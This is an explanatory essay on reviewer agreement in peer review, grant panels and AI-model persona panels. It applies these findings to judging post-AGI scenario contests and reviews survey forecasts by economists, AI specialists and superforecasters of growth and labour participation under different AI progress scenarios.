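NeurIPS is one of the leading machine-learning conferences. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of the submissions at random and sent each paper to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report what happened to the 166 papers that went through the whole process:

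| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. But each accepted only about a quarter of the papers, and two committees that drew lots at those rates would have agreed on 61%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

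$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two committees it is (0.741 − 0.613)/(1 − 0.613), or 0.33, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Authors noticed a simpler result, that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of the experiment, run in 2021 with 882 papers and committees that didn't know about it. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with 35% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. This slightly overstates agreement, because it counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors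 withdrew both copies after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, kappa is 0.31. Again, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with a different committee.

On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. Another panel might likewise be united against a contest entry that all the judges love, even though the organiser would probably consider the matter settled.

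The committees agreed less about the top papers. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues also calculated that if each committee had accepted only 16% of papers, the other would have rejected 63% of those accepted. The Future of Life Institute was about as selective, choosing 14% of its entries as finalists. If its judges agreed about as well as NeurIPS reviewers do, a second panel would have replaced more than half of the finalists.

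Afterwards, the organisers showed senior members of each committee the other committee's reviews of the disputed papers. In 48% of their answers, they called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% did they think the other one had been right. So much of the disagreement remained after they saw the other side's reasons, although they had already committed to a decision.

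Some researchers think kappa makes peer review look worse than it is. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German medical journal, recommends other measures, which show substantial agreement among the journal's reviewers about acceptance. When one verdict is rare, kappa can be low even if judges agree on most cases. Suppose two judges each pick 5 winners from 100 scenarios and have one winner in common. They agree on 92 scenarios, but kappa is only 0.16. Someone who wants to know whether the judges can rule out most of the entries may prefer the 92%. For a contest with prizes, kappa seems the fairer summary, because four of the five winners depend on which judge is choosing.

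### Scores for grants and journal articles

When reviewers give scores instead of verdicts, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in reviewers' scores that comes from differences between the items' underlying scores. The rest of the variance comes from individual reviewers' scores for the same item scattering around that item's underlying score. If the two variances are 1.5 and 3.5, the intraclass correlation is 1.5 / (1.5 + 3.5) = 0.3. This is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same set of items.

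Scientific reviewers' ratings typically have an intraclass correlation of about 0.3. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Average agreement was 0.34 on the intraclass correlation and related measures, and 0.17 on kappa. Larger studies found less agreement, probably because journals publish small studies mainly when the results are impressive. Agreement did not differ detectably between natural and social scientists. Bornmann and colleagues cite the sociologist Stephen Cole's explanation that researchers in every science lack consensus about work at the frontier, however much they agree about the textbooks.

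In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated grant review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They gave 25 real applications to 43 reviewers and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Elizabeth Pier explains in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent from one application to the next, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

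Pier's NIH reviewers may have been able to tell strong applications from weak ones, but they had no weak ones to read. All 25 applications had won funding, which put them in roughly the top 18%. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that the intraclass correlation must fall when the items are similar in quality, because there is less real difference for reviewers to detect. They analysed 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and got 0.34 for a single reviewer. When they kept only the best two-thirds, the estimate fell to zero. They chose the best applications by the same scores that they then analysed, which exaggerates the drop, but a narrower range of quality still lowers the correlation.

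In contests with finalists, judges who have sensibly removed the worst entries may hardly agree on how to rank the rest, and the prizes depend on that ranking.

A much larger experiment also found low agreement, though again with fairly good proposals. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used scores from 412 scientists who each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, so about 26 people read each one. NIH had funded half of these proposals and turned down the other half, though it later funded revised versions of the rejected ones. For overall merit, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only about 0.2.

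*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, draws on 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for one reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected specialists in an application's subject to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may see more problems to argue about, or they may have received the harder applications. Either way, an organiser shouldn't assume that replacing generalists with economists and historians would make a panel agree more.

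Differences in strictness between reviewers explained little of the disagreement. Reviewers' stable habits accounted for only 3% of its variation, so training people to use the scale the same way would probably not help much. Most of the variation came from particular applications and from how particular reviewers read them. Reviewers with more responsibility for an application, who presumably spent longer on it, disagreed about 6% less.

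Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, described agreement as good among reviewers of 24,897 proposals to a European research programme. Each proposal had three reviewers, whose scores typically lay only about 5 points from the proposal's average on a 100-point scale. But close scores can mean that reviewers give everything a similar mark. Among the four Norwegian funders, the one whose reviewers' scores were closest together also had the lowest intraclass correlation, because its applications all scored much alike.

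### What a small panel can and can't fix

Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels some of their individual errors. If one reviewer's reliability is $R$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $n$ reviewers:

$$R_n = \frac{nR}{1+(n-1)R}$$

With $R = 0.3$, three reviewers reach $0.9/1.6$, or about 0.56, and ten reach $3/3.7$, or about 0.81.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average |
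|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 |

Researchers often call 0.75 good. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the Norwegian funders, who use about four or five reviewers per application, would need between 8 and 14 to reach it.

A reliability of 0.56 means that if a second panel of three scored the same scenarios, the two panels' averages should correlate at about 0.56. NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at similar levels, 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. So a panel of three scenario judges who agreed about as much as scientific reviewers ordinarily do could reject a fair number of weak entries but would pick many of its winners by luck. The organiser could recruit more judges, or give equal prizes to a larger group of entries instead of naming one the best.

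Discussion, an alternative to recruiting more reviewers, increased agreement within panels but not between them in the NIH imitation. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic on which 0 means chance agreement. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. An organiser who records only the final scores would see the 0.67 and could mistake it for accuracy. Collecting scores before the meeting as well costs nothing and avoids this mistake.

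The Spearman–Brown formula also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose a scenario deserves 7 out of 10 for plausibility, but ten economists have all learned the same growth model and take off about 3 points for fast growth. Their scores scatter around 4, and adding more such economists brings the average closer to 4. If they mark down every fast-growth scenario and no others, their shared error looks like a real difference between scenarios, and the intraclass correlation goes up.

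Errors are usually shared only in part. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of $r$, then averaging $n$ reviewers is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

When $r$ is 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth slightly less than 2. Adding a second discipline to the panel might therefore help more than adding eight more economists, even though it would probably lower the measured agreement.

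Cortes and Lawrence make the same point with an example from their own field. Two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Forscher and colleagues found that grant reviewers agreed most about applicants' merits, and suspect that the reviewers simply counted past publications and grants. Judges in a scenario contest could similarly agree because they all favor famous authors.

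Some people who study peer review distrust high agreement. Bornmann and colleagues quote the statistician John Bailar, who thought that too much agreement meant the reviewers were too similar and some were redundant. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that disagreement can be useful, but argue that this is true only up to a point. If swapping the reviewers would often reverse the decision, the outcome depends more on who reads an application than on what it contains, however good each reviewer's reasons are.

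Because seven years had passed, Cortes and Lawrence could also compare the 2014 scores with later citations, a measure from outside the panel. Among accepted papers, the scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but significant (0.22). Citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers cover a narrow range, but nobody can run even this check on the 2050 scenario.

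### Would scenario reviewers agree more or less?

Reviewers would probably agree less about post-AGI scenarios than about machine-learning papers. Machine-learning reviewers share a training and have read thousands of papers of the same kind. When NeurIPS asked them a less familiar question, which papers needed an ethics review, they agreed much less. In the 2021 experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. Judging whether a post-AGI society is plausible seems more like the ethics question than like checking whether a proof is correct.

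Reviewers can also disagree because they weight criteria differently when combining them into one score. Suppose two judges agree that scenario A deserves 8 for plausibility and 4 for imagination, and that scenario B deserves 4 and 8. A judge who gives plausibility 70% of the weight scores A at 6.8 and B at 5.2. One who gives it 30% gets the reverse, so they pick different winners despite agreeing on every criterion. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this happens at NeurIPS, where reviewers combine rigour, clarity, originality and significance as they see fit. They suggest scoring each criterion separately and letting the organisers decide on the weights.

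Scoring each criterion separately would remove the disagreement between these two judges, but it may not increase agreement much in general. Erosheva and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers agreed no better about individual criteria than about overall merit, and sometimes worse. In Forscher and colleagues' data, an organiser would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 on a proposal's significance, compared with 12 for its overall impact. Separate scores are still worth collecting because they show whether two judges disagree about the future or only about what the prize is for.

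Some scenarios contain outright mistakes, such as firms that spend the same profits twice. Reviewers should agree about these once they notice them. At NeurIPS, though, some split decisions arose because one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Discussion should help in these cases, since a reviewer who has found an error can show it to the others.

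In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the best. This seems to support the common claim that reviewers agree more readily about bad work than good work. But much of the gap may arise because when most items fail, two reviewers will often reject the same one by chance. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, one committee rejected about 83% of the papers that the other rejected, and accepted about 50% of those the other accepted. Chance alone would have produced about 74% and 26%, so in both cases agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

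A contest open to everyone may have an advantage because its entries probably vary more in quality than applications from professional scientists do. If some entrants ignore the rules or repeatedly contradict themselves, reviewers will agree that those entries are worse, and the intraclass correlation will rise. But a higher correlation would be little evidence that the same reviewers could choose between two careful accounts of 2050.

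### AI models as reviewers

Panels of ten are expensive, so organisers may be tempted to use AI models as reviewers. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tested something close to this with economic forecasts. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters while playing 2,368 personas, such as an economist who studies business cycles in Europe and America. The personas forecast inflation, growth and unemployment across 50 survey rounds from 2013 to 2025.

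The GPT-4o personas were about as accurate as the human panel, which had about 56 members per round. For rounds up to 2023, for example, the median persona's forecast of the next year's inflation was off by 0.95 percentage points on average, compared with 1.00 for the median human. GPT-4o might have remembered some of those outcomes from its training data, but it stayed competitive in the six rounds after its training data ended. It also had help from the prompt, which Iadisernia and Camassa say included past medians from the human survey.

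The personas hardly disagreed. In a typical round, the middle half of the human forecasts for the next year's growth spanned 0.3 percentage points, while the middle half of the personas all gave the same number.

One model produced the answers for all 2,368 personas from the same economic data, and the personas' biographies made almost no difference. When Iadisernia and Camassa removed the biographies and ran the model 100 times per round, the average error changed by only 0.01 percentage points. The panel was effectively one forecaster answering 2,368 times, so its agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 2,368 people would be. If the model's errors from one persona to the next had a correlation of 0.9, the whole panel would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent forecasters.

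The human panel's median was about as accurate as the AI panel's, but readers could also take wide disagreement among its members as a sign that a question was hard. The AI panel's members nearly all agreed, even in years when the panel was wrong by a full percentage point, so readers had no such sign.

Better personas might help a little. Iadisernia and Camassa mention a similar study of the American survey in which Anne Lundgaard Hansen and colleagues based personas on real participants' backgrounds and found that removing the personas did reduce accuracy. Today's models are also far more capable than GPT-4o, but a more accurate model can still repeat its own mistakes in every persona. Using models from several companies would be a better start. These models learn from much of the same text, though, so an organiser would have to measure how often they make the same errors. The organiser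 can do this for short-term forecasts, because the results soon arrive, but not for the 2050 scenario.

AI models look more useful for narrow tasks with written criteria. To select their personas, Iadisernia and Camassa gave a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, detailed criteria for deciding whether each biography concerned the euro area, dealt seriously with monetary policy and avoided taking sides. On a sample of 50 biographies, kappa between the model and human raters was between 0.61 and 0.81, roughly twice what the NeurIPS committees achieved on a much harder task. A model could probably check in the same way whether a scenario states who owns the machines, how people get their income and what firms do with their profits. This is much easier than judging whether those statements are plausible.

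## Surveys of economists and AI specialists about a world with very capable AI

Contest panels rarely have more than ten members, and most publish little beyond a verdict. A survey can collect numbers from hundreds of people and let readers compare professions. The most detailed survey about the economic effects of very capable AI is by Karger and colleagues. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents took about eight hours on average, much longer than a contest judge can spend on one entry.

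### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

All the questions were about the United States. Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might have reached by the end of 2030.

With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but more slowly than most people.

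With moderate progress, AI can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days. It drafts novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing, and it can drive a taxi anywhere a human driver can.

In the rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or even days, and it can run a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive could. Robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world. This scenario is close to most definitions of AGI, but it also includes very good robots.

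In the scenarios, AI counts as having a capability only if it is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents judge how widely people would use it.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The other groups gave similar answers, with averages for rapid progress between 13% (superforecasters) and 18% (the public). All groups then forecast the economy under each scenario. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual output growth, in per cent. "2030" means the average from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and "2050" the average from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050.

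| Group | Slow, 2030 | Moderate, 2030 | Rapid, 2030 | Slow, 2050 | Moderate, 2050 | Rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| AI specialists | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

American output grew by about 2.4% a year in the five years before the survey, and by about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973. So the typical economist thinks that even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the economy will grow more slowly in the late 2040s than it did after the Second World War. The AI specialists expect faster growth, at 5.3% a year, but that is far below the 20% in the hypothetical scenario of 2050. The median AI specialist put only a 10% chance on growth above 9.3%.

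Respondents also forecast labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and the share of national wealth that the richest tenth of households own. These are the medians for rapid progress, in per cent:

| Group | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Richest tenth's share, 2030 | Richest tenth's share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 59.3 | 55.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
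| AI specialists | 60.0 | 54.0 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| Superforecasters | 59.0 | 54.6 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| General public | 60.2 | 58.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

Labour force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and the richest tenth owned 71.2% of wealth in 2023. The economists expect participation to fall. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million workers, to AI, and most of the rest to an ageing population. More than half of adults still work or want to in this version of 2050, even though machines can do most jobs.

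### What the forecasters disagree about

Two economists who forecast different growth rates for 2050 may disagree about how good AI will become, or about how very good AI would affect an economy. Tom Cunningham argued in *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* (2025) that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into parts with different causes.

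They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Even if they knew the scenario, both would be uncertain about growth, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points with rapid progress and 0.6 without.

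Now pick one of the two at random, pick a scenario using her probabilities, and pick a growth rate from her forecast for that scenario. If $Y$ is the growth rate, $R$ the scenario and $I$ the forecaster, the variance of $Y$ is the sum of four terms:

$$V[Y] = E[V[Y\mid R,I]] + E[V(E[Y\mid R,I]\mid R)] + E[V[E[Y\mid R]\mid I]] + V[E[E[Y\mid R]\mid I]]$$

The total for A and B is 6.05. The first term, each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, is $0.25 \times 0.9^2 + 0.75 \times 0.6^2$, or 0.47, where 0.25 is the average probability of rapid progress. The second term, their disagreement about growth within a scenario (8% versus 6%, and 2% versus 2.4%), adds 0.19.

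Replacing their separate growth forecasts with shared averages, 7.6% with rapid progress and about 2.2% without it, isolates the effect of their different probabilities. The average for rapid progress is closer to A's 8% because she considers that scenario four times as likely as B does. With these averages, A would expect growth of 4.4% overall and B 2.8%. The variance of those two numbers, 0.65, measures their disagreement about AI progress. The remaining 4.74 arises because neither knows which scenario will happen.

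So A and B disagree more than three times as much about progress as about its effects. The real economists show the opposite pattern:

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | A and B | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
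| A forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

For growth in 2030, disagreement about AI progress accounts for 0.3% of the variance and disagreement about its effects for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest, about 84%, comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. The economists' forecasts differ, but each economist considers such a wide range of growth rates possible that the ranges mostly overlap.

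The AI specialists disagree about effects even more than the economists do. This disagreement accounts for 31% of the variance in their growth forecasts for 2050 and 62% of the variance in their participation forecasts.

Other answers also suggest that Cunningham was wrong about these respondents. Some economists gave rapid progress a higher probability than most of their colleagues did, but they did not expect higher growth if it happened. Their median forecast of growth by 2030 in that case was 3.3%, compared with 3.5% among the other economists.

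### How far the 0.3% can be trusted

The 0.3% is so low partly because most economists expect the economy to grow at nearly the same rate whether or not AI progresses rapidly, so their disagreement about AI progress has little effect on their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. If it added 20 points, the same move would raise expected growth by 2.7 points.

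Another problem is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecasts for 2030 cover the five years up to the start of that year. In the rapid scenario, AI might reach its full abilities months after that period ends. Much of the growth respondents were forecasting would therefore come before AI became very capable, when its effects should be smaller.

The 2050 forecasts have the opposite problem, because the scenarios don't specify what happens to AI between 2030 and 2050. One economist wrote that the state of AI in 2030 would have very little bearing on its state in 2050, and expected AI to level off at different times in different scenarios. If another economist expects AI to keep improving throughout the 2040s, the two disagree about AI progress, but the calculation counts this as disagreement about AI's effects. Cunningham could therefore be right about much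 more than 0.3% of the variance in the 2050 forecasts.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Each scenario combines abilities such as programming, writing and robotics, so two people could imagine different machines for the same scenario. They think this mattered little, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

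The calculation also required them to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario, which hides disagreement about which of the two will happen. This probably makes little difference. The economists' median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress in 2030 are only 0.6 points apart, so by a rough estimate, separating them would move one or two per cent of the variance from effects to progress. That is several times the reported 0.3%, but far less than 16.1%.

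Finally, they capped growth forecasts at 10% so that a few outliers would not dominate the variance. This is sensible for describing typical economists, but it treats a forecast of 30% growth the same as one of 10%. The debate over explosive growth is largely about whether rates like 30% are possible.

### More disagreement within professions than between them

Karger and colleagues found that forecasts generally differed more within groups than between them. For example, if progress is rapid, the middle half of the AI specialists' growth forecasts for 2050 runs from 3.1% to 10%, and the middle half of the economists' runs from 3% to 4.5%. The gap between the two medians is 1.8 points, much smaller than the spread among the AI specialists.

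A median can also obscure a split between two groups with very different forecasts. Ten superforecasters thought rapid progress would bring growth of at least 5% by 2030, and their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 30%. Among those who expected slower growth, the median was 59%. The median for all superforecasters, 54.6%, suggests a moderate decline because it combines a smaller group who think most people won't have jobs with a larger group who think most still will.

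Some individual respondents were similarly divided. One superforecaster reasoned that AI might let people live indefinitely, in which case nobody could afford to pay their pensions and nearly everyone would have to work. Alternatively, a small number of managers might do whatever AI couldn't, while everyone else lived like today's retirees. The superforecaster considered both futures about equally plausible. A single number for labor force participation would describe neither future well.

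An organiser who wants a range of opinions therefore can't rely on inviting one person from each profession, because an economist and an AI specialist picked at random may both expect growth of about 4%. It would be safer to ask candidates for a few forecasts first and choose people whose answers differ.

### A participant's objections

Peter McCluskey, the investor who reviewed *The Age of Em*, took part in the survey as a superforecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and test predictions, helped run the survey. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), McCluskey says he expected to disagree with most other participants but was still shocked by how much he did.

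McCluskey had no record of his answers, but he did have the ones he gave to similar questions in a separate survey in February 2026. He put the chance of rapid progress at 49% and forecast economic growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10% chance that it would be below 11%. Growth of 32% a year would make the economy about 260 times as large after 20 years, compared with 1.6 times as large at the 2.5% a year that the typical economist and superforecaster expected for the late 2040s.

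His argument for such growth resembles Hanson's argument about copying workers, but with AI in place of ems. Growth would then depend on something like how quickly factories can build robots, and manufacturing can expand by well over 20% a year. He saw no sign that other participants had considered this model.

He suspected that they had relied too heavily on past growth instead. Karger and colleagues accept that this is possible, since the survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions. They did not compare these answers with those of people who hadn't seen the charts, so nobody can measure the effect. A future survey could hide the charts from a randomly chosen half of its respondents.

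However, people don't always move towards the numbers they are shown. Respondents also saw that an earlier group of experts had, on average, expected 22% of a future expert panel to call AI progress rapid, but the economists gave that scenario only 14%. Their growth forecasts were higher than most official ones. Without assuming any scenario, they expected 2.5% a year both up to 2030 and in the late 2040s. Eight of nine other forecasts for the years up to 2030 were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two available for the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%. So the economists had allowed for AI, but far less than McCluskey had.

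The checks on the answers may have made the forecasts slightly more cautious. Karger and colleagues emailed respondents whose numbers looked inconsistent or surprising, including anyone who forecast growth above 30%, and invited them to check for mistakes. Respondents could keep their answers, and some had surely mistyped. But the researchers would not have emailed someone who gave a typical forecast for no good reason. After revisions and exclusions, the superforecasters' median for rapid progress in 2050 fell from 4.5% to 4%.

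McCluskey's most interesting objection is to how Karger and colleagues treat diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. They separate what AI can do from how fast businesses adopt it. He thinks this may be reasonable for the next few years but wrong over ten years or more, because sufficiently capable AI can speed up its own adoption. Suppose an insurance company needs ten years to retrain its staff and replace its old software. A new insurer run mostly by AI would have no staff to retrain and could take the old company's customers long before then.

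That is a good criticism of any forecast that copies the speed at which factories adopted electric motors. It also explains why forecasters who seem to disagree about diffusion may really disagree about AI. But the new insurer would still need a licence, money to pay claims, and customers willing to trust it. Governments decide some of this, including who gets a licence, however good the AI is at insurance.

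McCluskey also questioned who had answered the survey. Karger and colleagues listed 2,209 people at AI companies, before removing duplicates, and 30 of them completed it. McCluskey had expected AI experts to forecast growth for 2050 five or ten times higher than those in the survey did. He wondered whether the only employees willing to take time off work to respond were those who expected AI to have the least effect.

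The response rate is low enough that the 27 people from industry in the final sample may not represent their colleagues. Participants earned $100 an hour, which is probably little incentive for a senior engineer at a leading AI company. The sample could also be skewed toward people who worry about AI's effects, if they are more eager to answer questions about them.

The economists who took part were unrepresentative too, being younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to experienced economists and those in North America, which noticeably changed some results. In the forecasts that assumed rapid progress, the economists' median for growth in 2050 fell from 4% to 3.5%, and their median for participation fell from 58% to 55%. Karger and colleagues made no such correction for the AI specialists, who had answered even less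 often.

### The economists' case for caution

Economists wrote long explanations of their forecasts, and their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that AI would take time to raise productivity. Electric motors, cars and personal computers all took decades to do so across the economy. One economist noted that the typical manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity. They expected AI to spread faster, but thought companies would still need time to reorganise and deal with regulation.

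Others mentioned shortages, because power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, whatever AI can do in principle. Some expected an ageing population, less immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of the gains. Karger and colleagues report that several doubted a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has.

The lack of a precedent is the weakest of these reasons, because no rich country has ever had machines that could do most jobs. Bottlenecks are a better reason, because someone who disagrees can ask how quickly AI and robots could build a power station, and which steps would still take years.

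Another economist argued that growth would be fastest while businesses were adopting AI, and would slow once they had used up the easy gains. The 2050 question could miss that faster growth because it covers only the last five years before 2050. Suppose output grows by 15% a year throughout the 2030s, quadrupling over the decade, and growth then falls back to 3% by the late 2040s. A forecaster who expected this would give almost the same answer as one who expected AI to change very little, even though the first forecaster expects a much larger economy by 2050.

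Bayesian Investor finds this slowdown implausible, since AI would remove the shortage of workers that normally limits growth. But the economists' other answers suggest that few of them expected an earlier boom. Assuming rapid AI progress, they expected the median household to earn $100,000 in 2050, adjusted for inflation, compared with about $80,600 in 2023, and average life satisfaction to be slightly lower than it is now.

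Some respondents doubted that output would still be a useful measure. One economist saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2050 and entered −100% growth for the worst case, as instructed if human economic activity had ceased. The economist entered 20% for the best case, "material utopia for all", and added that the numbers become "somewhat meaningless at this point".

McCluskey thinks this economist recognised that extreme growth was possible but was unwilling to put a useful number on it. He suspects that even 20% is too low for a utopia. He agrees that people may no longer care about output in 2050, but thinks it would still show something important about how much the world had changed.

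Both have a point. Someone who expects either extinction or utopia has a definite and rather alarming view of the future, and a growth rate is a poor way to express it. But if forecasters refuse to distinguish 20% from 50%, nobody can compare their views with McCluskey's or find out where they disagree. An organiser could also ask such people about physical quantities, such as how much electricity the country will use or how many robots it will have, since these questions would still make sense even if prices no longer did.

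The economist's remark also shows how much a table of medians leaves out. Some economists had considered a transformed society and found that the survey's units didn't fit it, but a reader who sees 3.5% growth might think the profession had considered such a society and found it unlikely.

### Do the professions differ? A second panel

Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which FRI also runs. Every month, FRI surveys the same panel of economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's first report, in 2025, found no systematic differences between the forecasts of the four groups of experts.

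In February 2026, the panel answered a shorter version of the survey on the economic effects of AI. These are its median forecasts for 2050 if progress is rapid, in per cent, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets:

| Group | Annual growth | Labour force participation |
|---|---|---|
| 54 economists | 4.0 (3.1 to 5.6) | 55.0 (47.0 to 60.4) |
| 126 AI specialists | 6.0 (3.7 to 11.1) | 52.0 (44.4 to 60.0) |
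| 51 computer scientists | 5.5 (3.8 to 10.0) | 50.0 (30.0 to 57.0) |
| 54 superforecasters | 3.4 (2.5 to 5.1) | 55.8 (50.0 to 60.0) |
| 706 members of the public | 5.0 (3.5 to 7.8) | 60.0 (53.0 to 65.0) |

The professions do seem to differ here. People who work on AI or study it expect faster growth than economists do, and a quarter of the computer scientists think participation will fall to 30% or less. But the ranges overlap heavily, and the groups are small enough that chance could explain some of the gaps. The professions may also agree about AI itself and differ only in their predictions of how it will affect society.

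The computer scientists' answers fit that idea fairly well. Their median probability for rapid progress was 15%, lower than the economists' 20%, yet they expected such progress to have larger effects. Computer scientists know more than economists about what AI can do, but the two professions differ most here on jobs and output, where economists have more training.

This panel also provides some evidence about McCluskey's worry that the wrong people had answered. It recruited its AI specialists separately, and 20 of the 76 industry members who completed its first three surveys worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Its AI specialists forecast growth of 6% in 2050, compared with 5.3% in the other survey. The difference should be larger if busy employees with dramatic expectations had refused the other survey but joined this panel, though they may have refused both.

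Expectations about AI progress may have been changing quickly. In February 2026, the panel's economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice the median among economists in the other survey, most of which took place earlier. The superforecasters' median rose from 10% to 15%. Karger and colleagues can't separate the effect of the later date from that of asking different people. The economic forecasts in the two surveys were still very similar. When no scenario was assumed, the economists' median forecast for growth by 2030 was 2.5% in both.

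### How wording moved the answers of machine-learning researchers

The best-known surveys of machine-learning researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that questioned authors at leading conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Their forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but the surveys remain some of the best evidence on how much a question's wording affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.

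Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would meet the same standard for every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance only by 2116.

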